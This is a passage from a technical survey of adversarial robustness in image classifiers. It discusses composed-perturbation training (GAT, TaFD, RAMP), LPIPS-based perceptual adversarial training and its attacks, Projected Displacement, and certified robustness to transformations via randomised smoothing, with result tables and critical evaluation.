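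Training against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together on MNIST failed for another reason, called gradient masking. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which works well against L-infinity noise because most MNIST pixels are black. L1 and L2 attacks can push a few pixels above the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The network therefore looked robust to the training attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. Adding more perturbation types to training does not help if the training attacks cannot find the network's mistakes.

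### Training on composed attacks

A classifier that is robust to each of several perturbation types may not be robust to their combination. The networks in the table lost a further 10 to 21 points when the attacker split the budget between noise and rotation-translation. Jordan and colleagues trained a network directly on noise combined with flow, but its accuracy under that combination was still below 10%.

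Generalised adversarial training (GAT), introduced by Hsiung and colleagues, trains a classifier on combinations of up to six perturbation types. It starts from a network already trained against L-infinity noise, because training from scratch proved unstable. For each batch, GAT applies hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise in an order that is either random or learned, depending on the version. The attack takes seven gradient steps on each type in turn and applies all six, even if an early one already fools the network. GAT then updates the network's weights using the resulting images.

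The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. AutoAttack uses only L-infinity noise, with a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The two composed attacks use the learned order.

| Network | No attack | Hue | AutoAttack | Colour changes + rotation | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 87.0 | 70.8 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
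| CIFAR-10, GAT, random order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, learned order | 82.1 | 80.6 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, noise-trained | 62.4 | 38.1 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, GAT, random order | 60.0 | 51.0 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Training against noise made the networks worse than ordinary ones at handling colour changes combined with rotation. GAT reversed this, and the GAT network was roughly four times as accurate as the noise-trained network on ImageNet under both composed attacks. But the attack with all six perturbation types still fooled the GAT network on about 80% of the ImageNet pictures it had classified correctly.

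The tradeoff was lower accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, where the GAT network scored 20.9% and the noise-trained network 28.9%. This loss may not show up under a weaker attack. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the GAT network with a learned order scored slightly higher than a noise-trained one under 20-step PGD, at 54.1% against 53.3%, but lower under AutoAttack, at 38.2% against 44.2%.

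Training also takes a lot of computation. Six perturbation types with seven steps each require 42 gradient steps per batch, compared with seven for noise alone. On CIFAR-10, training took about 16 hours on eight graphics processors with random orders and 28 hours with learned ones. On ImageNet, it took about three days on 64 processors. Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders there to save time.

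Training on randomly altered pictures gives much of the benefit against colour changes and rotation with less computation. In another CIFAR-10 test, Hsiung and colleagues first applied random colour changes and rotations to the training pictures, then continued training a TRADES network against noise on them. Accuracy under the composed colour and rotation attack rose from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for GAT with random orders. Under all six perturbation types, accuracy was 1.5% for the original network, 9.8% with the random changes and 20.1% with GAT, so searching for the worst composition mattered more when the attack included noise.

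GAT's advantage also varies between combinations. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet when the attacker made one other change before adding noise.

| Change before the noise | Noise-trained network | GAT network |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 64.2% |

GAT was clearly better only for hue, where the attack may turn a red truck cyan. For the other four changes, the attack fooled the GAT network more often, though the gap for rotation was negligible. This weakens Hsiung and colleagues' claim that GAT is robust to any combination of the tested attacks, and gives little reason to expect GAT to do better against slight colour changes with noise on ImageNet. GAT did better on CIFAR-10, where the version with random orders kept 28.9% accuracy under brightness, contrast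 and noise together, compared with 19.1% for the noise-trained network.

The tests gave the attacker full access to the network's gradients. GAT changes only the training and adds no component that blocks gradients, so the attack needed no special adaptation. The composed attacks took ten steps per type instead of seven and used PGD instead of AutoAttack for the noise. But they used the same six types and limits as the training, so the tests did not measure whether GAT also protects against a type missing from training, such as StAdv.

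A stronger search could lower the figures further. Using an earlier version of the attack, Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* that the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had 16.1% accuracy under all six perturbation types in a learned order. The later version, with the same limits, reduced this to 3.7%.

### RAMP and TaFD

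Two more recent methods try to reduce the conflict between perturbation types instead of only changing which attack the network trains on. RAMP, from 2024, aims for robustness to a union of norm balls. According to *TaFD*, it uses gradient projection, which adjusts conflicting weight updates, and logit pairing, which encourages similar scores for copies of an image attacked in different ways.

TaFD, from June 2026, sends attacked pictures through different parts of the network depending on the type of attack. It uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into fine and broad waves. Noise mostly changes the fine waves, while recolouring mostly changes the broad ones. During training, TaFD averages the pattern of changes for each known attack and sorts the attacks into six groups. A small classifier learns to predict the group from the attacked picture. At several points in the main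 network, the predicted group selects one of six specialised branches, each with its own filter on the waves. The network then combines the branch's output with that of a shared path.

This resembles detecting black edges and sending the image to a model specialized for rotations, except that TaFD learns the groups and shares most of the network between them. In one test, removing the wave filters but keeping the branches lowered average accuracy from 31.9% to 29.4%. Without group detection, it fell to 26.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from the routing.

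The table shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 of ResNet-34 networks, all trained on the same seven attacks. ACE is another recolouring attack. The last column averages accuracy over two noise attacks and five colour attacks.

| Training method | No attack | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | ACE | ReColorAdv | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 73.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 16.7 | 25.6 |
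| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 19.8 | 31.9 |

TaFD had the highest average accuracy, but five of the seven attacks averaged were colour attacks. RAMP matched a network trained only against L-infinity noise and was nearly twice as accurate as TaFD under L-infinity attack. TaFD would be at most 13.6% accurate against an attacker who could choose among all seven attacks, because that is its accuracy against the strongest one.

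TaFD's developers got the RAMP figures by retraining it on colour attacks, which it was not designed for. Under L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10, RAMP kept 3.3% accuracy with the ResNet-34 architecture and 35.8% with MobileViT-XS. This gap suggests a tuning problem, so the comparison is weak evidence against RAMP.

TaFD again had the highest average on CIFAR-100 when the developers replaced four of the colour attacks with StAdv and an attack that alters pictures through a generative model. It averaged 28.8%, compared with 23.1% for the average rule. Its gain against StAdv was small, at 22.2% compared with 20.5%.

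TaFD chooses a single branch, which blocks the gradient, so it needs tests adapted to the defence. Its developers replaced the choice with a smooth weighted average when computing gradients. They also attacked the main network and the small group classifier together. This often made the group classifier choose wrongly, but it lowered the main network's accuracy no further than the standard attack did.

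That result is less reassuring than it looks because the attacker had to pursue two goals at once, and the developers think the goals interfered with each other. A better test might be to attack each of the six branches in turn, require the group classifier to select that branch, and keep the most damaging image.

TaFD's experiments apply each attack separately. Combined attacks would be a particularly useful test of its design, because an image with both noise and recolouring fits two groups, but the network can send it to only one specialised branch.

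## Defining and defending a perceptual threat model with LPIPS

A defender who trains against noise, warps and recolouring has to list the attack types in advance, and an attacker may use one that isn't on the list. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi propose training against every change that people cannot see, whatever its type. Their perceptual threat model contains every image whose true perceptual distance from the original is below the threshold at which people notice a difference, and that threshold may vary from picture to picture. A sticker on a road sign doesn't change the sign's class, but the model excludes it because people can see it.

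The neural perceptual threat model is the set of all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS compares a neural network's activations for two pictures, and it stands in for the true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute. Networks trained on images from this set were much harder to fool for an attacker who could choose one of several perturbation types. However, an attack that searched the set directly still fooled them on most pictures, and they did slightly worse than a noise-trained network in a later test with combined perturbations.

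### One bound for several kinds of change

A norm ball has to be large to include even a slight warp, as the earlier example of a one-pixel shift showed. A network's activations respond to edges and textures over small regions, so an edge that moves slightly probably produces similar activations nearby. A mild recolouring doesn't move the edges.

Laidlaw and colleagues attacked images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with L-infinity noise, L2 noise, JPEG changes, StAdv and ReColorAdv, then measured how far each attacked image was from its original. The L2 and L-infinity distances varied widely between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were similar. One LPIPS bound can therefore include all five kinds of change without including very large changes of any one kind.

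They also found that nearly all the pictures vulnerable to L2 noise or StAdv were vulnerable to an LPIPS-bounded attack. This is weaker evidence, because an attack that fools a network on most pictures will overlap with almost any other attack. The overlap does not show that the noisy or warped pictures themselves are inside the LPIPS ball.

### Perceptual PGD

Both attacks change the pixel values directly and try to raise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. Like ordinary PGD, Perceptual PGD (PPGD) takes a step that raises the loss and then projects back into the allowed set, but both operations are harder with LPIPS.

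The attacker wants the step that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS size. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each activation changes as each pixel value changes. A small step δ changes the activations by about Jδ, so its LPIPS size is about the length of Jδ. The problem and its exact solution are:

```
maximise    g · δ
subject to  length of Jδ  ≤  η

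solution:   δ  =  η × (JᵀJ)⁻¹ g  /  length of J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ g
```

Suppose a picture has two pixel values, LPIPS is twice as sensitive to the first as to the second, and g is (6, 4). J then has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a step size η of 0.05, the formula gives δ = (0.015, 0.04), which raises the loss by about 0.25. A step of the same LPIPS size along the plain gradient would raise it by about 0.21. The formula changes the second value more, although the loss depends more on the first, because LPIPS is less sensitive to the second.

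For a 224 by 224 colour image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so inverting it is impractical. PPGD instead solves JᵀJδ = g approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of JᵀJ with a series of vectors v. The attack estimates Jv by moving the image a tiny distance along v and measuring how much the activations change, then uses backpropagation to multiply the result by Jᵀ. PPGD runs five conjugate gradient iterations per attack step, which gives only a rough solution when there are so many pixel values.

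If the new picture is outside the LPIPS bound, PPGD projects it back with a version of Newton's method. Suppose the LPIPS distance is 0.56, the bound is 0.5, and the distance falls by 0.7 per unit of L2 distance moved in the steepest direction. To reach 0.49, slightly inside the bound, the method moves the picture by 0.07 / 0.7 = 0.1 in that direction. The rate changes as the picture moves, so the method repeats this step, usually two or three times.

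Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a simpler projection that moves the picture straight back towards the original, finding the right point by repeatedly halving the search interval. This scales down the whole change, including the parts that fool the network. The paper describes each projection as the one it uses throughout, but its main results match the figures for Newton's method.

### The Lagrangian attack

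The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, allows the picture to leave the LPIPS ball during the search and charges a penalty for doing so:

```
maximise over the picture x̃:
    loss(x̃)  −  λ × max( 0,  LPIPS distance − ε )
```

The penalty is zero inside the bound ε and λ times the excess distance outside it. With a bound of 0.5 and a distance of 0.7, the penalty is 0.002 when λ is 0.01 and 20 when λ is 100. LPA runs five rounds of gradient steps, starting with λ at 0.01. If the picture is outside the bound at the end of a round, LPA multiplies λ by ten for the next one. If the final picture is still outside, LPA projects it back to within the bound.

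LPA also sets its step sizes in LPIPS distance, but it avoids the large matrix. It moves in the gradient direction and uses a short trial move to estimate how far to go. For example, if an L2 move of 0.1 changes LPIPS by 0.02, an LPIPS step of 0.5 needs an L2 move of about 2.5. The steps shrink from ε to a tenth of ε during each round.

### Which network measures the distance

LPIPS compares images using a network's activations. An attack is self-bounded if the classifier under attack supplies those activations and externally bounded if a separate network does. The choice greatly affects the attack's strength. On one ImageNet-100 classifier trained with the new method, accuracy was 53.8% under self-bounded LPA and 2.4% under LPA bounded with AlexNet. The AlexNet bound was 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the self-bounded attack, because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large.

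A likely reason is that the classifier computes its scores from its own activations. Fooling it usually requires changing those activations substantially, which the limit on a self-bounded attack prevents. AlexNet's activations may change less in response to the same change in the image. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for all their main tests, partly because a self-bounded limit means something different for every classifier.

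### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, keeps the min-max form of ordinary adversarial training and replaces the norm ball with the LPIPS ball:

```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of
    [ max over x̃ with LPIPS distance from x ≤ ε  of  L(θ, x̃, y) ]
```

Running full LPA at every training step would take too much computation, so PAT uses a shorter version called Fast-LPA. It makes a single ten-step run, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. In the self-bounded version, Fast-LPA takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for ten-step PGD. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100. To protect clean accuracy, PAT attacks only the training images that the network already classifies correctly.

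Self-bounded PAT computes the distance from the activations of the classifier being trained, so the distance changes during training. Externally bounded PAT computes it from a fixed AlexNet. The table shows results for several versions on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The union is the share of images the network classifies correctly under every one of four attacks (L-infinity noise, L2 noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv).

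| Version of PAT | No attack | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded, bound 0.5 | 82.4 | 46.4 | 21.9 |
| The same, with projection | 83.9 | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| The same, without raising λ | 85.1 | 27.8 | 8.1 |
| The same, attacking every training picture | 74.5 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| AlexNet, bound 0.7 | 80.0 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
| AlexNet, bound 1.0 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

Adding the projection cut the union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. Much of PAT's robustness therefore comes from training on images outside its stated bound. Training at a bound of 0.4 without the projection gave results close to training at 0.5 with it, which supports this explanation.

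The CIFAR-10 test attacks were also larger, on average, than the training bound. Their average LPIPS distance was 1.13 when measured with AlexNet, compared with a training bound of 1.0, and 0.88 when measured with a self-bounded PAT network, compared with a bound of 0.5. PAT protects against changes somewhat beyond its bound, but on CIFAR-10 it is only partly true that one modest LPIPS ball covers all these attacks.

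### Results against one perturbation type at a time

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues used the medium bounds from their human study, including a noise bound of 4/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent. The union covers the five attacks in the middle columns.

| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
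| L-infinity noise | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Random type per batch | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The best comparison is between AlexNet-bounded PAT and L2 training. The two networks perform almost equally on unaltered pictures, noise and JPEG changes, but PAT is about 16 points better under StAdv, which warps the image, and 10 points better under ReColorAdv, which changes its colours.

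The CIFAR-10 results are less clear-cut. The worst-type network was trained against all four attacks. Manifold regularisation, a defence by Jin and Rinard, trains with random changes instead of attacks.

| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
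| Worst type | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Self-bounded PAT roughly ties with worst-type training on the union, which is still a good result because PAT was not trained on any of the four attacks and took about a quarter of the time to train. AlexNet-bounded PAT clearly leads at 27.8%, but its clean accuracy is more than 12 points below that of the worst-type network. Worst-type training required too much computation to run on ImageNet-100, so PAT's large lead there is over weaker baselines.

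AlexNet-bounded PAT even beat a network trained against StAdv, by 64.5% to 53.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better only because it had trained on larger warps. They were probably right, since doubling the limit in StAdv training raised accuracy under the standard attack to 76.1%. PAT also resisted random blur, weather effects and similar damage slightly better than either kind of noise training did.

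LPA is the most serious problem for PAT, leaving the best network with 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. PAT protects against several familiar attacks, but it does not make the network robust to the whole threat model it is trained against.

### Whether people would see the changes

LPA's success would matter less if people could easily see that its images had been altered. At the bound of 0.5 used in these tests, participants in the ImageNet-100 study reported a difference in 27% of pairs of an original image and its LPA version, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. The paper's description of these attacks as imperceptible is therefore overstated.

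The defence is still weak at a tighter bound of 0.25. People noticed a difference in 14% of LPA pairs at this bound, yet LPA reduced the AlexNet-bounded network's accuracy from 75.7% to 23.5%. The attack therefore fooled the network on about 69% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

PPGD looks weaker than LPA at the same LPIPS bound, but its changes are also harder to see. At a bound of 1.0, people noticed 25% of PPGD pairs and the network made errors on 91.8% of the pictures. For LPA at 0.5, people noticed 27% of pairs and the network's error rate was 98.4%. At similar visibility, the gap in error rate between the two attacks is fairly small.

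Nobody in that study looked at CIFAR-10 images, so we don't know how visible an LPIPS distance of 0.5 or 1.0 is on those much smaller images.

### Blind spots in the measure

The errors in LPIPS described earlier also affect the defence. If LPIPS underrates visible changes, PAT trains the network to resist changes it didn't need to resist, which may reduce clean accuracy. LPA searches for high-loss images inside the bound, so it may tend to find images whose changes LPIPS underrates. This could explain why people noticed LPA's changes more often than PPGD's.

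If LPIPS overestimates the size of an invisible change, as it can with faint noise, PAT does not train on that change. This is especially worrying if the classifier is sensitive to the same noise, because the excluded images are then the ones most likely to fool it. Self-bounded PAT is open to this problem because the classifier being trained also sets the limit on allowed changes. Its results under separate attacks show some robustness, but they cannot rule out weaknesses to other attacks.

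In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced LPIPS in both attacks with their adversarially trained version. PAT networks on CIFAR-10 were fairly robust to the LPIPS versions of the attacks but highly vulnerable to the R-LPIPS versions. This might mean that R-LPIPS includes harmful changes that LPIPS misses. It might also mean that the same numerical bound allows larger changes under R-LPIPS, because its different weights can produce smaller distances. A human study of the attacked pictures would help separate these explanations.

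Later perceptual measures could replace LPIPS in the same training method. The robust CLIP networks of Croce and colleagues are plausible candidates because they match human judgments of similarity better than LPIPS does and are harder to attack. Croce and colleagues used them to rank and retrieve similar images, including to filter harmful content, not to define a threat model. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* also warns against relying on any single perceptual model, and that warning would apply to these networks as much as to LPIPS.

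### Combined perturbations

The LPIPS ball can include combinations of changes because it doesn't limit how many types of change produced a picture. The version of LPIPS used for PAT is a Euclidean distance between activations, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If noise moves a picture by 0.25 and a warp then moves it by another 0.25, the result is at most 0.5 from the original. But if each change moves it by 0.5, the result may be as far away as 1.0. A bound that covers each type of change at full strength may therefore exclude their combination.

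The union accuracies of 32.5% and 27.8% do not measure accuracy against combined attacks, because each attack started from the original picture and none combined its changes with another's. An attacker who can combine the types can also use any one alone, so accuracy against a perfect combined attack would be at most these figures, and possibly much lower.

Hsiung and colleagues later tested PAT networks on combinations of noise, colour changes and rotation on CIFAR-10. The table compares them with a noise-trained network and with GAT, which trains on combinations. Figures are accuracies in per cent, and the combined attacks use the learned order.

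| Attack | Noise-trained | PAT, self-bounded | PAT, AlexNet | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 82.4 | 71.6 | 82.1 |
| Noise, 20-step PGD | 53.5 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 46.6 |
| Noise, AutoAttack | 49.2 | 30.2 | 28.8 | 41.9 |
| Hue, saturation, noise | 30.8 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 43.5 |
| Brightness, contrast, noise | 19.1 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| Colour changes + rotation | 21.3 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 66.6 |
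| All six types | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 21.8 |

Both PAT networks did worse than the noise-trained network under every combination, partly because they were weaker against noise to begin with. Adding brightness and contrast changes to the noise reduced their accuracy by a slightly smaller proportion. Self-bounded PAT fell from 41.2% under PGD to 17.9%, while the noise-trained network fell from 53.5% to 19.1%. This is at most a faint sign that PAT's broader training helps with combinations.

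The test also matches PAT's aim poorly. Three of the combinations let the attacker rotate the hue fully around the colour wheel, which people would usually notice, so many of the attacked images fall outside the perceptual threat model. A fairer test would combine noise with StAdv or ReColorAdv, give each a tight limit, and check that the results still look unaltered to people.

In the two noise rows, switching from PGD to the stronger AutoAttack lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by about 4 points and the PAT networks' by 11 and 13. Tests with weak attacks therefore seem to overstate PAT's robustness more than that of ordinary noise training. StAdv, ReColorAdv and the combined attacks all use simpler searches than AutoAttack, so PAT's measured accuracy under them may also be too high.

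### Later tests and successors

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), the largest independent re-evaluation, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine perturbation types at 20 strengths each. A network's score under each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained specifically against that attack. If PAT keeps 30% accuracy and the specialist keeps 60%, PAT scores 50. A network's worst-case score is its lowest across all the attacks.

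PAT came second on this worst-case ranking with a score of 3.04, behind PAT with variation regularisation at 3.30. This regularisation, from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, encourages similar outputs for any two attacked versions of the same picture. Winning means little when scores are this low, because each of the 16 networks did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. Both PAT networks were also outside the top three for average score, and their clean accuracies were among the lowest.

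PAT had the best average score of any network against StAdv, at 50.35, so its advantage on warps held in the independent test. No network scored above 38.48 against elastic attacks, which bend the picture more smoothly. Longer PAT training improved the worst-case score for every perturbation type except elastic. However, the strongest attack settings change the pictures much more than slightly. L-infinity noise, for example, reached about 0.1, a size at which Sharif and colleagues had found that people often mislabelled pictures.

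Dai and colleagues also trained PAT with a million extra computer-generated images, which raised its average score to 69.14. They call this the best result so far, but they measured it with weaker noise attacks than they used for the leaderboard. They acknowledge elsewhere that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

*MultiRobustBench* criticises the combined benchmark of Hsiung and colleagues because one hue shift or rotation applied to the whole image is a weaker attack than StAdv or ReColorAdv. This objection to the choice of components is reasonable, but *MultiRobustBench* applies each attack type separately, so it cannot show whether PAT or its regularised successor is robust to a combination of the stronger attacks.

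Other researchers have moved from training the classifier to purification, which uses a generative model to clean each picture before classification. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) lists results under the original PAT settings on CIFAR-10. Self-bounded PAT kept 30.2% accuracy under L-infinity noise, 34.9% under L2 noise and 46.4% under StAdv. DiffPure, a purification method from 2022, kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks, and its accuracy on clean pictures was also higher.

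The purifiers' lead on noise may be partly an artefact of the attack. Purifiers often involve randomness, which makes gradients unreliable unless the attacker averages them over many runs. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) also reports that purification handles unseen perturbation types better than PAT. But in its experiments, adversarially trained networks gave more consistent results than earlier purifiers, including DiffPure, across AutoAttack and a version of PGD that averages gradients. The comparisons in *AToP* also apply noise and StAdv separately, so they don't show whether a purifier can remove faint noise from a picture that an attacker has also warped.

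## Threat models that do not rest on one distance

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, but it still relies on one distance, so any error in LPIPS becomes an error in the threat model. Researchers have also tried to define the permitted changes by their direction, by the settings of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, by a set of attacks held out of training, or only by whether people still agree on the class. Most of these alternatives allow changes that people can notice.

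### Projected Displacement

A norm gives a change and its opposite the same size, even if one moves a picture towards another class and the other moves it away. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose Projected Displacement, a measure that depends on both the direction of the change and the picture. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. A straight line from a picture of a horse to a picture of a truck must leave the horse class somewhere, so every training picture of another class supplies an unsafe direction.

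For a picture x and a pixel change δ, the threat is:

```
threat(x, δ) = max over reference pictures r of other classes of

                  max( 0, δ · u )
               -----------------------
               ½ × length of (r − x)

u = (r − x) / length of (r − x)
```

The numerator measures how far the change moves the picture towards r. A threat of 1 means the change has moved the picture half the distance towards some picture of another class. To save computation, Muthukumar and colleagues choose 50 representative training pictures per class, which gives 49,950 directions for each ImageNet picture.

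Suppose a picture has two pixel values, (0.5, 0.5), and the reference pictures of other classes are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Raising the first value by 0.2 covers half the distance to the first reference, so the threat is 1. Half the distance to the second reference is 0.25, so lowering the second value by 0.2 gives a threat of 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. Lowering the first value or raising the second by 0.2 moves away from both references, so the threat is 0. All four changes have the same size under every Lp norm.

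PGD can work with this limit because halving a change halves its threat. The limit also applies to combination attacks, because the threat of two pixel changes added together is at most the sum of their separate threats.

In one ImageNet example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all had an L-infinity size of 240/255. Their threat values were 0.38 for a saturation change, 0.82 for random noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turned the picture into another class. A threat limit of 1 excludes the class change but also the blur, even though the blurred picture still shows a rose hip.

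Muthukumar and colleagues then applied 30 types of damage, each at five severities, to 5,000 ImageNet images. They compared the average threat of each type with the average threat of replacing an image with one from another class. Much of the noise, blur and compression had a low threat despite a large L-infinity size. Some blur, noise and occlusion (patches covering part of the image) exceeded the L-infinity limit of 0.5 even at the lowest severity. The most severe weather effects and digital changes had a high threat. Muthukumar and colleagues attribute this to the loss of most of the image's information. DreamSim separated the damage from the class changes about as well as the threat measure did, but it needs large pretrained networks and human judgements.

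A class change is easy to detect when it replaces the whole photograph. In the earlier goldfinch example, an L2 change of only 19 turned the bird into a pineapple. Under the formula, a change of that size can get a threat of 1 only if some reference picture is within an L2 distance of 38, or about 25 of the 255 steps per pixel value. Two unrelated photographs normally differ by much more, so the measure would almost certainly rate this change as safe.

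This problem comes from the halfway rule, which is a guess. An ideal version of the formula divides by the exact distance at which the true class changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, in this version, no change with a threat of 1 or less can alter the true class, but nobody knows those distances for real photographs.

They also tested six robust ImageNet networks with AutoAttack inside an L-infinity ball of 16/255, then projected the attacked images into the Projected Displacement set. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. They take this as a sign that the extra limit removed unsafe changes. However, by the paper's notation the limit on the threat was also 16/255, or about 0.06, so the projection removed many changes that count as safe under the measure. They also applied the extra limit only after the attack, and an attack designed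 for both limits would probably lower the accuracies.

### Certifying a range of transformations

A threat model can instead list the permitted transformations and their limits, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees. The attacker then chooses only a few numbers, which makes it possible to prove that no choice changes the classifier's answer. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) does this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most common answer.

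Take a change in brightness. The smoothed classifier adds a random amount to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 0.4. Suppose the network answers "horse" for 90% of the copies and "truck" for 10%. In the worst case for the defender, all the "truck" answers come from copies brightened by more than 0.51, since 10% of the bell curve is above that point. An attacker who brightens the picture by 0.3 first moves the whole curve up by 0.3, and the share of "horse" answers falls to 70%. It reaches 50% only when the attacker brightens the picture by 0.51. In general, the answer cannot change if the attacker's shift is smaller than

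```
σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )
```

Here pA and pB are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Li and colleagues estimate the shares from up to 100,000 random copies, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong estimate.

The argument works because brightening twice is the same as brightening once by the total. Rotation lacks this property because each turn blends neighbouring pixels, so two turns of 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30. Li and colleagues therefore sample closely spaced angles and smooth the classifier with pixel noise, which gives each rotated picture an L2 radius within which the answer cannot change. They then calculate how far a picture rotated to any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled picture. If that distance is always smaller than the radius, the certificate holds for the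 whole range of angles. For example, a radius of 0.20 and a largest distance of 0.08 leave a margin of 0.12, which can cover a little added noise.

Blur, shifts, brightness and contrast can be smoothed together, and rotation or scaling can be combined with brightness and noise. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks were adapted to the defence.

| Permitted changes | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed network, attacked | Smoothed network, certified |
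|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10° | 65.4 | 76.4 | 70.6 |
| Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10% | 56.8 | 76.0 | 70.2 |
| Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10%, L2 noise 0.05 | 29.6 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30%, L2 noise 0.05 | 2.6 | 61.8 | 51.2 |
| Brightness ±40%, contrast ±40% | 9.6 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| Slight blur, shift up to 5 pixels, brightness and contrast ±10% | 5.6 | 67.8 | 58.2 |

Most of the certified figures are within 10 percentage points of the accuracy under attack, so the proofs are fairly tight. On ImageNet, with looser limits, Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of images against blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast together, and 26.6% against rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes and noise.

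The noise limit is an L2 size of 0.05, which on a CIFAR-10 picture is about a quarter of one 8-bit step per pixel value, while noise at the usual bound of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74. The certificates therefore give almost no guarantee against warps or colour changes combined with noise at the usual bound. The brightness and contrast proofs also assume that pixel values can go below black or above white, but ordinary image files clip them.

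Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the network smoothed for rotation classified 46.2% of them correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Certifying one ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. The type of smoothing depends on the attack, so the table does not describe a single classifier with all these guarantees.

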